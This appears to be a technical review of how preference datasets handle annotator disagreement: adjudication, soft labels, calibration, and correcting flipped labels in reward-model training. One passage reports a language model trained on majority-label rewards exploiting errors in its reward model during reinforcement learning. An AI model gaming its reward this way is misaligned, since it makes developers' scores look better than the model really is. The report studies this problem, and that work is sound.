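| Earliest version | 53.4% | |
| Revised by the model alone | 53.1% | none |
| Experts edited the model's changes (best result) | 53.7% | 0.9 hours |
| Experts answered questions (best result) | 60.5% | 3.0 hours |
| Experts labeled and explained disputed utterances | 64.9% | 2.8 hours |
| Experts' own final version | 57.8% | about 300 hours for the whole project |

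The model could identify unclear rules but could not determine what the experts wanted, so its revisions alone did not help, and editing them hardly helped either. Explaining real cases worked best, nearly doubling performance on the labels that had caused the most disagreement.

The comparison with 300 hours is misleading because the experts tried the faster methods only after finishing those six months of work, and their explanations drew on everything they had learned. He et al. also studied only one project with two experts, who had produced the test labels themselves.

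When the experts later changed the guidelines, they did not revisit labels they had already agreed on. Some test labels may therefore follow older rules, which could have lowered the score of the final version. A curator who revises guidelines needs to relabel earlier items, or the dataset will contain two standards under the same label names.

Clearer rules can also produce agreement on questions of taste. Annotators told to prefer the shorter of two similar answers will disagree less often, but only because someone has decided the question for them. Such a rule is reasonable for a developer who wants consistent behavior, as long as nobody treats the resulting agreement as evidence of what users prefer.

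### Models as adjudicators

A model can also adjudicate. Negi, Waskow and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators*, tested this on product and restaurant reviews. Three models extracted each opinion from a review, along with its target and whether it was positive or negative. The best of the three then used the review and all three sets of answers to produce a final set. The researchers scored the results with F1, which combines the share of extracted opinions that are correct with the share of correct opinions that the model found.

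Adjudication improved on the best single annotator by 1.5 to 3.8 points across four datasets with models of about 4 billion parameters, and by 0.5 to 1.8 points with models of about 30 billion. With models of about 14 billion, it made the labels worse, lowering the score on one restaurant dataset from 63.4 to 61.7. Replacing that adjudicator with a smaller model trained to reason step by step raised the score to 66.5. Negi and colleagues suggest that reasoning matters more than model size for this task.

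The best voting rule beat the model adjudicator in 7 of 12 comparisons. But the adjudicator won every comparison with voting on a harder task that also required a category for each opinion, although its best score on laptop reviews was only 19.0. Annotation and adjudication together cost 2 to 4 cents per sentence, compared with about 55 cents for one human annotation.

These models are small by current standards, and the task has human gold labels to check against. Preference pairs often have no correct answer, but a judge model tends to pick a winner anyway. Zhang and colleagues found that a judge model chose a winner in 73.8% of MultiPref pairs with diverging preferences, almost the same rate as for pairs where annotators agreed (73.1%). Using such a model to adjudicate would turn many real disagreements into confident labels.

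### How disputed items distort a test

Unsettled items in a test set can change which training policy looks best. Suppose that on 70% of the items, 95% of people prefer the same response, and on the other 30%, only 60% do. The gold label for each item is one randomly chosen person's vote. A reward model that always predicts the majority's choice would score

0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 60% = 84.5%

If the curator drops the contested items, the same reward model scores 95%, even though the model has not improved. The score also depends on how many people vote on each item. If each gold label is the majority of three votes, the model scores 88.9% on all the items and 99.3% on the clear ones.

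Dropping contested items can also reverse a ranking. Imagine two reward models, one trained without disputed pairs and one trained with them:

| | Trained without disputed pairs | Trained with disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the majority on clear items | 97% | 95% |
| Predicts the majority on contested items | 50% | 90% |
| Score on all items | 79.6% | 80.8% |
| Score on clear items only | 92.3% | 90.5% |

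The second model scores higher than the first on the full test but lower on the filtered one. A curator who filters the training and test sets the same way will therefore tend to conclude that filtering works. Even on the full test, the second model's large advantage on contested items raises its total by only 2.4 points, because the gold labels for those items are nearly random.

Reporting separate scores for clear and contested items avoids much of this problem. With enough votes per item, a curator can also test whether the model's probabilities match the vote shares, which shows whether the model is less certain about items that split the voters.

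### Removing divisive prompts from a benchmark

Zhang and colleagues argue that tests of general ability should include only items on which people largely agree. They developed a way to find divisive items in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests in which a judge model scores the answers. A reward model predicts how annotators' ratings of a response would be distributed from 1 to 5. The response's divisiveness is the predicted probability of a 1 multiplied by that of a 5. For example, a response with predicted probabilities of 30% for a 1 and 40% for a 5 has a divisiveness of 0.12, while one with 2% and 40% has a divisiveness of 0.008.

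The researchers averaged this value over five leading models' answers to each prompt, ranked the prompts, and read the 50 most divisive, about 5% of the benchmark. In 21 of them, the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse, and in eight the request was underspecified. The benchmark's judge model preferred the complying answer in every dispute over refusal. In six of the underspecified cases, one model asked the user for clarification, and its answer lost in five of them.

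In MultiPref pairs where annotators disagreed about whether to comply or refuse, a judge model chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both responses were refusals, the judge usually preferred one that offered a solution or encouraged professional help. Refusals that plainly stated the model could not comply won only 22% of the time. On ambiguous requests, responses that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for those that asked what the user meant. A clarifying question is useful mainly because it leads to a better answer, which a benchmark that scores a single reply does not measure.

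A developer might reasonably decide that a model should refuse if any sizable group of users thinks it should, or that it should ask before guessing. On disputed prompts, that model loses points for following a consistent policy, and its lower score is treated as lower ability. If the developer then trains the next model to score better, that model will comply more and ask less, even though the annotators never agreed that it should.

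Zhang and colleagues recommend that benchmark creators examine such prompts and remove them. Reading them first is important because 21 of the 50 fell into neither of the two categories. Removing all of them would also mean that the benchmark no longer measures how models handle contested requests. A separate test could keep these prompts and score each model against its developer's stated policy, for example by checking whether the model refuses or asks for clarification when that policy calls for it.

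## Training on soft labels

A soft label records how the annotators split, such as 0.6 for response A after a three-to-two vote. Flipping and adjudication leave each pair with one winner, and dropping removes the pair. With soft labels, the curator doesn't have to decide who was right, but careless votes count as much as considered ones.

### The gap that a soft label asks for

A soft label p turns the Bradley–Terry loss into a weighted average of the loss for a win by A and the loss for a win by B. If d is the reward gap, r_A − r_B, then

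loss = −[p log σ(d) + (1 − p) log σ(−d)]

where log is the natural logarithm. The slope of this curve is σ(d) − p. It is zero where σ(d) = p, so the best gap is

d = log(p/(1 − p))

For a three-to-two split, this is log 1.5, or 0.405. Training widens a gap below that value and narrows a gap above it.

The majority label sets p to 1, which makes the slope σ(d) − 1. This is negative at every gap, so training keeps widening the gap, more and more slowly but without limit. A dropped pair adds nothing to the loss, and its gap depends on what the reward model learns from other pairs. The table shows how strongly each policy pushes the gap in A's favor.

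| Current gap | Soft label of 0.6 | Majority label | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | +0.48 | +0.88 | 0 |
| 0 | +0.10 | +0.50 | 0 |
| 0.405 | 0 | +0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.28 | +0.12 | 0 |

A five-to-zero vote gets no such restraint, because its soft label is also 1.

A curator can get the same effect by entering every vote as a separate training example. Three votes for A and two for B add up to

3 × [−log σ(d)] + 2 × [−log σ(−d)]

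which is exactly five times the soft-label loss for p = 0.6. The best gap is the same, but a pair with five votes now counts more than a pair with three. This matters in a dataset like HelpSteer2, where NVIDIA collected extra ratings when the first three were far apart. Training on every rating gives those contested items more weight, unless the curator divides each pair's loss by its number of votes.

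*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024; not the Skywork-Reward-V2 team) proves a more general version. If the labels for a pair average to the share of people who prefer A, the expected loss is the same whether each label is a single vote, a three-level rating with 0.5 for a tie, or the exact share. The finer labels are less noisy, which helps when data is limited.

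The experiment measured the benefit by treating a strong reward model's probabilities as the true vote shares and training two small reward models on different versions of the labels. With the exact shares, the two models scored 81.9% and 87.0% on RewardBench. With one random vote per pair, they scored 76.7% and 82.4%. Three-level labels recovered most of the difference. But on held-out pairs from the training dataset, the versions were within about half a point of each other. Because the shares were simulated, the experiment measures the harm from noisy labels but provides little evidence about real disagreement.

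Liu, Pan and colleagues also tested pairs labeled as ties, which most developers discard. With the total number of pairs fixed, they could make three quarters of them ties and still get about the same RewardBench accuracy, but models trained only on ties learned nothing useful. Ties also curbed overconfidence. Without them, one model's average loss on held-out pairs was 6.48, compared with 0.69 for a model that scored both responses in every pair equally. With 25% ties, the trained model's loss was 0.60.

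### From the reward gap to the trained model

A reward model that has learned a 60–40 split does not produce an assistant that splits its answers 60–40. If reinforcement learning fully maximizes the score minus the penalty for drift, then

odds of A over B after training = odds before training × exp(d/β)

Suppose the two responses were equally likely before training and the gap is 0.405. With β = 1, the model prefers A 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so it prefers A about 98% of the time. The soft label stops the gap from growing, but a slim majority can still determine nearly every answer.

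The same relationship holds in DPO, where the soft-label loss stops widening the gap at log(p/(1 − p)). With a label of 0.5, it pulls the relative probability of the two responses back to where it was before training. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) argues that such updates are unnecessary when either response would do. It proposes a different loss:

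loss = −log σ((2p − 1)d)

At p = 0.5 the loss is constant, so training ignores the pair. At p = 0.6 and a gap of zero, it pushes in A's favor by 0.10, the same as the ordinary soft-label loss, but it keeps pushing that way however large the gap grows. At a gap of 2, it still pushes in A's favor by 0.08, while the ordinary loss pushes the other way by 0.28. The method therefore gives less weight to contested pairs but continues to train on the majority's choice.

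The paper's reason for doing so is that an assistant should write the best answer rather than predict how people vote. The method beat the ordinary soft-label loss on summaries and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, especially when most labels showed only moderate confidence. But a language model supplied the soft labels, so they measured its confidence that one response was better. When labels are split because people want different things, the majority's choice is less clearly the best answer.

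### Why label smoothing is different

Label smoothing also replaces hard labels with probabilities, but it doesn't use annotators' votes. The developer moves a fixed share α of the probability from the recorded label and spreads it evenly over all the options, including the recorded one. For preference pairs with α = 0.2, every chosen response gets a label of 0.9. The loss is then lowest when the reward gap between the two responses is log 9, or about 2.2, whether the annotators were unanimous or split three to two.

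*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether this free method could replace real votes, using data from ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used two measures. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the annotators' vote shares, with 0 for a perfect match. Entropy correlation compares the spread of the model's probabilities with the spread of the votes, to show whether the model is uncertain about the items that divide people.

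Smoothing lowered the average KL divergence from 0.226 to 0.175 at best, while soft labels lowered it to 0.136. Entropy correlation stayed between 0.45 and 0.49 at all five smoothing settings, about the same as with majority labels, because a model can't learn which items are contested if every label is equally soft. Soft labels raised the correlation to 0.64. Very heavy smoothing matched the votes slightly better than soft labels on the most contested third of the items, but its KL divergence on the clearest third was more than twice as high.

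### The trouble with three votes

A soft label is only an estimate of how a larger group would vote. Suppose 60% of all potential annotators prefer A and three of them judge the pair. The standard error of the vote share is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 3) ≈ 0.28

so the label could easily be off by almost 30 percentage points. It can't even take the value 0.6:

| Votes for A | Probability | Soft label | Best gap | Majority label |
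|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 21.6% | 1 | unlimited | A |
| 2 of 3 | 43.2% | 0.67 | 0.69 | A |
| 1 of 3 | 28.8% | 0.33 | −0.69 | B |
| 0 of 3 | 6.4% | 0 | unlimited, for B | B |

If 60% of annotators would choose one label and 40% the other, the majority of three votes is the less popular label 35% of the time. With five votes, this still happens 32% of the time, and the vote share used as the soft label has a standard error of 0.22. Reducing that error to 0.05 takes about 100 votes.

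These errors partly cancel if the dataset contains many similar pairs. Their soft labels average 0.6, so a reward model that treats the pairs alike learns the right gap of 0.405. Majority labels and unanimous-only filtering exaggerate the preference no matter how many pairs there are. Soft labels from a few votes are therefore noisy but unbiased, which is their main advantage over the other two policies on matters of taste.

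Unanimous votes remain a problem because three matching votes are weak evidence that everyone agrees. One remedy is to add half an imaginary vote to each side. Three out of three then becomes 3.5 out of 4, or 0.875, with a best gap of 1.95. Unlike label smoothing, this correction fades as real votes accumulate. Kohli found that a similar correction let models trained on ten votes per item match the full vote distribution almost as well as models trained on 100, but it did not clearly help them identify contested items.

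### Reward models trained on majority labels and on all votes

Zhang and colleagues tested the two policies by training Llama-3-8B reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, once with majority labels and once with every annotator's vote as a separate example. They evaluated the models on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to whichever response it preferred, so the minimum is 0.5. For the regression models, which predict ratings from 1 to 5, it gives the average gap in rating points. Agreed preferences are pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, and agreed ties are pairs that most annotators called a tie.

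The last column shows how well a small gap identifies pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. It is the probability that such a pair has a smaller gap than one of the other pairs, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Dataset and model | Trained on | Agreed preferences | Agreed ties | Accuracy on individual votes | Identifying contested pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, Bradley–Terry | Majority labels | 0.79 | 0.66 | 66.3% | 0.458 |
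| MultiPref, Bradley–Terry | All votes | 0.67 | 0.58 | 64.8% | 0.438 |
| HelpSteer2, Bradley–Terry | Majority labels | 0.75 | 0.67 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| HelpSteer2, Bradley–Terry | All votes | 0.72 | 0.63 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| HelpSteer2, regression | Combined ratings | 1.57 | 0.86 | 66.9% | 0.488 |
| HelpSteer2, regression | All ratings | 0.68 | 0.34 | 67.5% | 0.481 |

Training on all votes worked much like label smoothing. It made the models less confident overall, but not about contested pairs in particular, and left their accuracy about the same. On MultiPref, the average probability for agreed preferences fell from 0.79 to 0.67. Zhang and colleagues report that the score gaps on contested pairs still resembled those on agreed ones. The regression model trained on combined ratings gave contested pairs an average gap of 1.22, and strongly contested ones 1.34.

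This is disappointing, because the soft-label loss is meant to produce a small gap on those pairs. The small number of votes per pair may partly explain it. But Zhang and colleagues' models that predict a range of scores reached 0.58 to 0.65 in the last column when trained on the same votes. The votes therefore contained some information about which pairs people dispute, and the models with a single score per response did not use it.

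*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* made a similar comparison with a smaller Llama model and also found that soft labels shrink the gaps. The effect on accuracy was mixed. For models trained on MultiPref, majority labels did better on RewardBench (75.9% against 71.7%), while soft labels did better on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences (59.3% against 57.1%). For models trained on HelpSteer3, soft labels did slightly better on both benchmarks.

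On PPE-P, the difference between soft and majority labels was clearer in the predicted probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. The MultiPref model scored 0.236 with soft labels. With majority labels it scored 0.295, which is worse than always predicting 50%.

The same paper used the MultiPref reward models to train a small language model and had a separate, larger reward model grade its answers. When the reward models only picked the best of several finished answers, majority and soft labels gave similar results. During reinforcement learning, the language model trained with majority labels soon got worse because it learned to exploit errors in its reward model's scores, while the one trained with soft labels declined less.

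This is some of the most direct evidence that soft labels help the final model, but it comes from one small model and an automatic grader. Some of the difference could come from the scale of the rewards. Larger reward gaps make the penalty for drifting relatively weaker, so a developer might get part of the benefit by keeping the majority labels and raising β, the penalty's weight. An experiment that tuned β separately for each reward model would show how much of the benefit comes from the votes.

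### How many votes are enough

Kohli also varied the number of votes behind each soft label. Models improved when trained on 100-vote soft labels instead of majority labels, and the table shows how much of that improvement they achieved with each number of votes.

| Votes per item | Matching the vote shares (KL divergence) | Identifying contested items (entropy correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
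| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

A handful of votes per item is enough to estimate roughly how large the majority is, but it takes 20 to 50 to learn reliably which items divide people. The pattern was similar on DICES-990, a set of 990 conversations that people rated as safe or unsafe. Three votes gave 90% of the improvement in estimating the size of the majority and 62% of the improvement in identifying which items divide people.

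These figures are for a fixed number of items, but a curator with a fixed budget could instead spread the votes over more items. The money for three votes on each of 3,000 pairs would also buy one vote on each of 9,000. The average label is right either way, and the second dataset covers more prompts. Kohli leaves open how to divide a budget between votes and items. Several votes per pair are more useful if the curator also wants to measure disagreement or check the trained model against it.

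Collecting extra votes for soft labels can also correct the majority label, so comparing soft labels with the old majority labels can overstate the benefit of softening. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, controlled for this using images of handwritten digits. They collected about six new annotations per image, which changed about 3% of the labels, and compared training on soft labels with training on the new majority labels. Soft labels improved accuracy by one to four points on images that annotators disagreed about. Testing the models against the new labels instead of the old ones raised measured accuracy by about three points regardless of which labels they were trained on, so correcting the labels mattered roughly as much as softening them.

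In other experiments, soft labels mainly improved the predicted probabilities. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on three datasets. Soft labels raised accuracy from 51.8% to 55.3% on ChaosNLI but made no clear difference to accuracy on politeness ratings or ambiguous photographs. KL divergence fell on all three, by 13%, 16% and 32% respectively.

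### Soft labels or sampled votes

A developer who has the individual votes can also train on one vote per item at a time. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) compared this with soft labels on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 50 votes each. One version drew a new label at random from each image's votes before every pass through the data. Another went through the recorded votes in turn. Both have the same expected loss as a soft label, but each training step is noisier, especially on contested images.

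With the full vote distributions, randomly sampled labels and soft labels did about equally well, with losses on held-out images of 0.505 and 0.510, compared with 0.728 for majority labels. With only 5 to 50 votes per image, sampled labels did better than soft labels. At five votes, the loss was 0.560 with sampled labels and 0.586 with soft labels. Each comparison used only five training runs, so none was conclusive on its own after correcting for the number of tests, but sampled labels did better in all 12. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found that the benefit was largest where the few available votes poorly represented the full distribution. The noise added by sampling may keep a model from fitting such labels too closely.

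Labels have to be resampled throughout training. When the researchers kept the same sampled label for 50 passes, the loss rose from 0.503 to 0.669. This helps reconcile their result with that of Liu, Pan and colleagues, whose reward models did worse when trained on one random vote per pair that never changed. The result is less applicable to reward models because they are typically trained on each pair only once or a few times, which leaves little chance to sample new votes. The image classifiers were trained on each picture 200 times.

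These studies of vote counts and sampling all used image or language classification, where a model picks from a fixed list of categories. A reward model has to score open-ended responses on a single scale, so 20 votes may not be enough for preference pairs, even though they are nearly enough for ChaosNLI.

### Calibration against the right target

A reward model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often people make each choice. Among all pairs where it gives A a 70% chance, about 70% of annotators' votes should go to A. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of predictions that match the label.

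Calibration error can give a better score to the wrong model if it is measured against majority labels. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A on each of 100 pairs, and enough of them vote that the majority label is always A. A model that correctly predicts 60% for A then has a calibration error of 40 points, because the label is A every time. A model that predicts 99% has an error of only 1 point, although its prediction is 39 points higher than the share of annotators who prefer A.

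Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, show how developers can make a model worse this way. They built an artificial dataset with two clear groups of items and one group that splits annotators 70–30. They applied temperature scaling, a common method that divides a classifier's raw outputs by one number, T, chosen to fit held-out labels. Fitting T to majority labels made the model more confident. The error measured against those labels fell from 3.3% to 1.1%, but the error against the annotators' actual distribution rose from 6.3% to 9.6%.

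The same reversal appears with real votes. In Kohli's experiment, calibration error against majority labels was 0.036 for the model trained on those labels and 0.098 for the soft-label model. Against the vote shares, the errors were 0.090 and 0.031, respectively. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) also reports that its method scores worse against majority labels, and attributes this to predictions that reflect the annotators' uncertainty.

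One solution is to compare the average prediction in each band with the average soft label. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (2026) develops such a measure for binary labels, which suits preference pairs. One vote per pair is still a fair test, because it goes to A 60% of the time when 60% of people prefer A. Tao and colleagues found that calibrating with a single randomly drawn annotation per item worked as well as using the full distribution. One raw vote is better for this purpose than a majority label based on five votes.

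Calibrating a trained model can also provide some of the benefit of soft-label training. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, studied severity ratings for cyberbullying comments, where all five annotators agreed on only 4.1% of comments. Adjusting the probabilities of a model already trained on majority labels gave most of the benefit of training on the vote distributions. The result held on an abuse dataset and an irony dataset, and retraining on the distributions added only a little.

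For a reward model, temperature scaling divides every gap between the scores of paired responses by T. This can correct general overconfidence, but it leaves the order of the gaps unchanged, so it can't make contested pairs easier to identify. In reinforcement learning, dividing all scores by T has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying the KL penalty coefficient β by T, so it adds little to what a developer could do by adjusting β directly.

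### What a label of 0.5 can mean

Even a perfectly measured soft label has the limit that Saravanan and colleagues proved for anonymous votes: it doesn't show why people disagreed. A label of 0.5 asks for a gap of zero in each of these cases:

- Two responses give the same correct recipe in slightly different words, and annotators pick one at random. A gap of zero is right, because users would be happy with either.
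- Two responses give long proofs, one of which contains an error that the annotators can't find. They guess, and the reward model learns that a valid proof is worth no more than a flawed one. Dropping the pair would be better, and an expert could settle it.
- Half of the annotators firmly want the assistant to answer a sensitive question, and half firmly want it to refuse. A gap of zero treats the two responses as interchangeable, although nobody in either group thinks they are.

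Soft labels can mix up how many people prefer a response with how strongly they prefer it. A label of 0.75 may mean that three of four annotators chose A, or that one annotator called A "slightly better". Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response. This gives the words a numerical meaning, but annotators then have to predict other people's opinions instead of reporting their own.

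When annotators split evenly into two opposed camps, the gap d is zero and exp(d/β) equals 1, so reinforcement learning doesn't change the odds between answering and refusing. If the starting model refused such questions 90% of the time, the trained model will still favor refusal nine to one, even though half the annotators preferred an answer.

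## Discounting labels and annotators judged unreliable

A soft label counts every vote equally, including careless ones. A curator can instead estimate how reliable each label or annotator is and give the less reliable ones less influence on training. Whether this is worth the effort depends on how much harm wrong labels do if left uncorrected.

### How much corruption reward models tolerate

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly reversed 10% to 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on them. With 10% reversed, the smaller model's accuracy on untouched test pairs fell by only 0.9 points, and with 30% reversed it was still above 61%. The average reward gap shrank much faster, halving at 16.3% corruption in the smaller model and 32.6% in the larger one. Shen and colleagues (2024) also found reward models robust to random flipping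 until it reached 30% to 40% of the labels.

Accuracy and the reward gap behave so differently because random reversals weaken a preference without changing its direction. If a share p of annotators prefer response A and a share ε of the labels are then reversed at random, the recorded share for A is

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

With p = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, this is 0.68. The best gap falls from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still scores higher, and accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. In theory, the ranking stays the same until half of the labels are wrong.

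In practice, reversed labels do change the rankings. With 10% of labels reversed, Wu's smaller model ranked 11% of test pairs differently from its uncorrupted version, and with 30% reversed, it ranked 20% differently. It also relied more on superficial features such as response length, whose correlation with the score rose from 0.16 to 0.29 with 30% reversed.

Wu then used the corrupted reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and graded the picks with an uncorrupted model. The benefit of choosing among more answers shrank as corruption increased and disappeared at 50%, where the labels contain no information. Yet the corrupted models' own scores kept rising as the number of answers grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the picks were steadily improving.

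Some language models tolerate less noise than these accuracy figures suggest. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Gao, Alon and Metzler in which a 10% increase in flipped labels could lower the trained model's win rate by 30%.

Random errors may also be the mildest kind. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest reward gaps, the reward signal nearly vanished, but reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did much less damage. This is hard to reconcile with other evidence. Wang and colleagues found that labels with a gap near zero are wrong almost as often as they are right, so reversing them should change little. If Wu's result holds more generally, errors are most harmful on pairs with small gaps, where annotators are least sure.

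Large errors can also go unnoticed. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, the dataset behind many of the experiments on dropping and flipping. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples, yet the bug was found only through a manual inspection months after release. Annotators may not notice a wrong label either. Wu asked 50 crowd workers to justify their choices, and in 200 cases secretly swapped in the response they had rejected. They objected in only 9% of these cases, and in many of the others they praised the rejected response. A written justification is therefore weak evidence that the recorded label is the one the annotator meant.

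### Correcting the loss with a small clean set

A curator who knows how often labels are wrong can correct for the errors in the loss. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a separate estimate for each item. A single rate would fit most collections poorly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* reports that the same error-finding tool flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 6.1% of UltraFeedback and 47.8% of SHP, a dataset with human labels. Rates also vary within a dataset, because some items are much harder to judge than others.

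CleanRM works on ratings of single responses, such as a thumbs up or down, and has three steps:

1. Set aside a small group of items with labels the curator trusts, for example from experts or repeated annotation. In the main experiments this was 5% of the training data.
2. Train a small network to predict two error rates for every other item. The first, μ, is the probability that a truly positive item has a negative label. The second, ν, is the probability that a truly negative item has a positive one. Training adjusts these rates until the corrected labels match those of trusted items with similar text.
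3. Train the reward model with a loss that uses the estimated rates.

If ℓ(1) is the ordinary loss for a positive label and ℓ(0) the loss for a negative one, the corrected losses are

positive label: [(1 − ν) ℓ(1) − μ ℓ(0)] / (1 − μ − ν)

negative label: [(1 − μ) ℓ(0) − ν ℓ(1)] / (1 − μ − ν)

With both error rates at 0.2, the loss for a positive label is 1.33 ℓ(1) − 0.33 ℓ(0). To see why this works, take many similar items that are all truly positive. About 80% have a positive label and 20% a negative one, so their average loss is

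0.8 × [1.33 ℓ(1) − 0.33 ℓ(0)] + 0.2 × [1.33 ℓ(0) − 0.33 ℓ(1)] = ℓ(1)

The corrected loss equals the loss that would result if every label were right, but only on average. The correction makes every label count for more, including the wrong ones, and relies on other labels to cancel the errors.

The weights grow quickly as the labels approach chance. When both rates are 0.45, the weights are 5.5 and −4.5, and small errors in the estimated rates become large errors in training. If the estimate is 0.05 too low, the reward model learns as though 7% of the labels were still wrong when the true rate is 0.2, and as though 25% were when it is 0.45. An estimate that is too high overcorrects and pushes the model toward more certainty than even perfect labels would justify.

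Pan and colleagues tested the method by converting the ratings in three datasets to positive or negative labels and then reversing some of them. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the original labels that each reward model explained. A negative value means the model's predictions were worse than predicting the average every time.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
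|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Corrected loss, one error rate for all items | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Best of 20 other methods | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Most of the gain came from estimating a rate for each item. But several other methods had a lower mean absolute error (the average distance between prediction and label) than CleanRM on all three datasets.

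The improvement carried over to trained language models. Pan and colleagues used reward models trained on the corrupted PKU-SafeRLHF labels to train two 8-billion-parameter language models, then measured how safely the language models answered harmful requests. On one test, HarmBench, Qwen3-8B scored 0.665 without correction, 0.749 with the strongest rival method and 0.794 with CleanRM. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 0.522, 0.667 and 0.696.

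These results show that the method can undo damage that the researchers introduced themselves. They treated the original labels in the three datasets as correct, even for items on which people may really disagree. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about what CleanRM does to an item on which people disagree for good reasons.

### Estimating flips from the pair itself

A preference pair needs only one error rate, ε. As *ROPO* (2024) points out, swapping the order of the two responses turns one kind of error into the other. Xu and colleagues estimate this rate for each pair without a clean set, in a method called FA-DPO. If p is the probability that the model in training gives to the recorded winner, the loss is

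loss = −log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

The expression in brackets is the probability of seeing the recorded label when a share ε of labels are reversed. A simple formula predicts ε from the lengths of the two responses, how improbable their text is under the model, and the size of the gap between them. Training alternates between improving this formula and improving the language model.

Depending on ε, the same loss can use a label in full, discount it, ignore it or reverse it. At ε = 0, the loss is ordinary DPO. Between 0 and 0.5, the pair counts for less. At 0.5, the bracket equals 0.5 whatever the model predicts, so the pair has no effect, as if the curator had dropped it. Above 0.5, training favors the response that the annotator rejected. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* derives the same range of treatments and notes that a genuine tie also belongs at the midpoint. A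 pair with ε near 0.5 might therefore come from a careless annotator or contain two equally good responses.

This loss and the corrected loss in CleanRM use the same information about errors but respond differently to a single label. The table compares how strongly the two losses and a soft label of 0.8 push the reward gap toward the recorded winner when ε is 0.2.

| Current gap | Label taken at face value | Soft label of 0.8 | Corrected loss | FA-DPO |
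|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | +0.88 | +0.68 | +1.21 | +0.23 |
| 0 | +0.50 | +0.30 | +0.83 | +0.30 |
| 2 | +0.12 | −0.08 | +0.45 | +0.09 |

A label that strongly contradicts the model has the most influence under the corrected loss and the least under FA-DPO. This makes FA-DPO more stable when a few labels are badly wrong, but slower to learn from an annotator who correctly disagrees with the model.

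To test FA-DPO, Xu and colleagues reversed up to 40% of the labels in two datasets, using a rule based on features of each pair. On UltraFeedback with 40% reversed, a 1-billion-parameter model picked the better response in 70.8% of clean test pairs after FA-DPO and 51.9% after ordinary DPO. The figure was 47.7% after rDPO, which uses the same error rate for every pair in the corrected loss. rDPO may have done worse than no correction because its weights are large at high error rates. With Llama-3.1-8B, FA-DPO raised the win rate against the starting model from 56.1% to 68.5%.

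The planted errors favored FA-DPO because they followed the kind of pattern it is designed to detect. On the original labels, the small model's win rate was about the same with FA-DPO as with DPO (66.9% and 67.0% on UltraFeedback, 88.7% and 87.0% on the other dataset).

Using length to predict errors is also risky, because many diverging preferences are about length. If labels are hardest to predict when one response is much longer than the other, FA-DPO can learn to discount these labels as unreliable, even if every annotator has a clear preference about length.

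### The same split as error or as preference

Loss correction and soft labels handle a divided vote in opposite ways. When annotators favor response A by three votes to two, a soft label represents the split as a fact about people's preferences, and the training target is a small reward gap of 0.405 between the responses.

Now suppose the curator treats the split as a 40% error rate. The corrected loss has weights of 3 and −2. If ℓ(A) is the loss for a win by A and ℓ(B) the loss for a win by B, the five votes average to

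0.6 × [3 ℓ(A) − 2 ℓ(B)] + 0.4 × [3 ℓ(B) − 2 ℓ(A)] = ℓ(A)

This is the same loss as for a unanimous vote, so the two dissenting votes have no effect and training widens the gap without limit. FA-DPO has the same optimum, because with ε = 0.4 its formula predicts a 60% vote for A only when p = 1.

Between these extremes lie many other explanations of the same vote, and each asks for a different gap:

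| Share who really prefer A | Error rate | Votes for A | Best gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 70% | 25% | 60% | 0.85 |
| 80% | 33% | 60% | 1.39 |
| 100% | 40% | 60% | unlimited |

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) distinguishes mislabeled data, where an annotator's error reverses the label, from uncertain data, where the comparison itself is ambiguous. The votes alone don't show whether a given pair is mislabeled or uncertain, just as they don't show other causes of a split vote.

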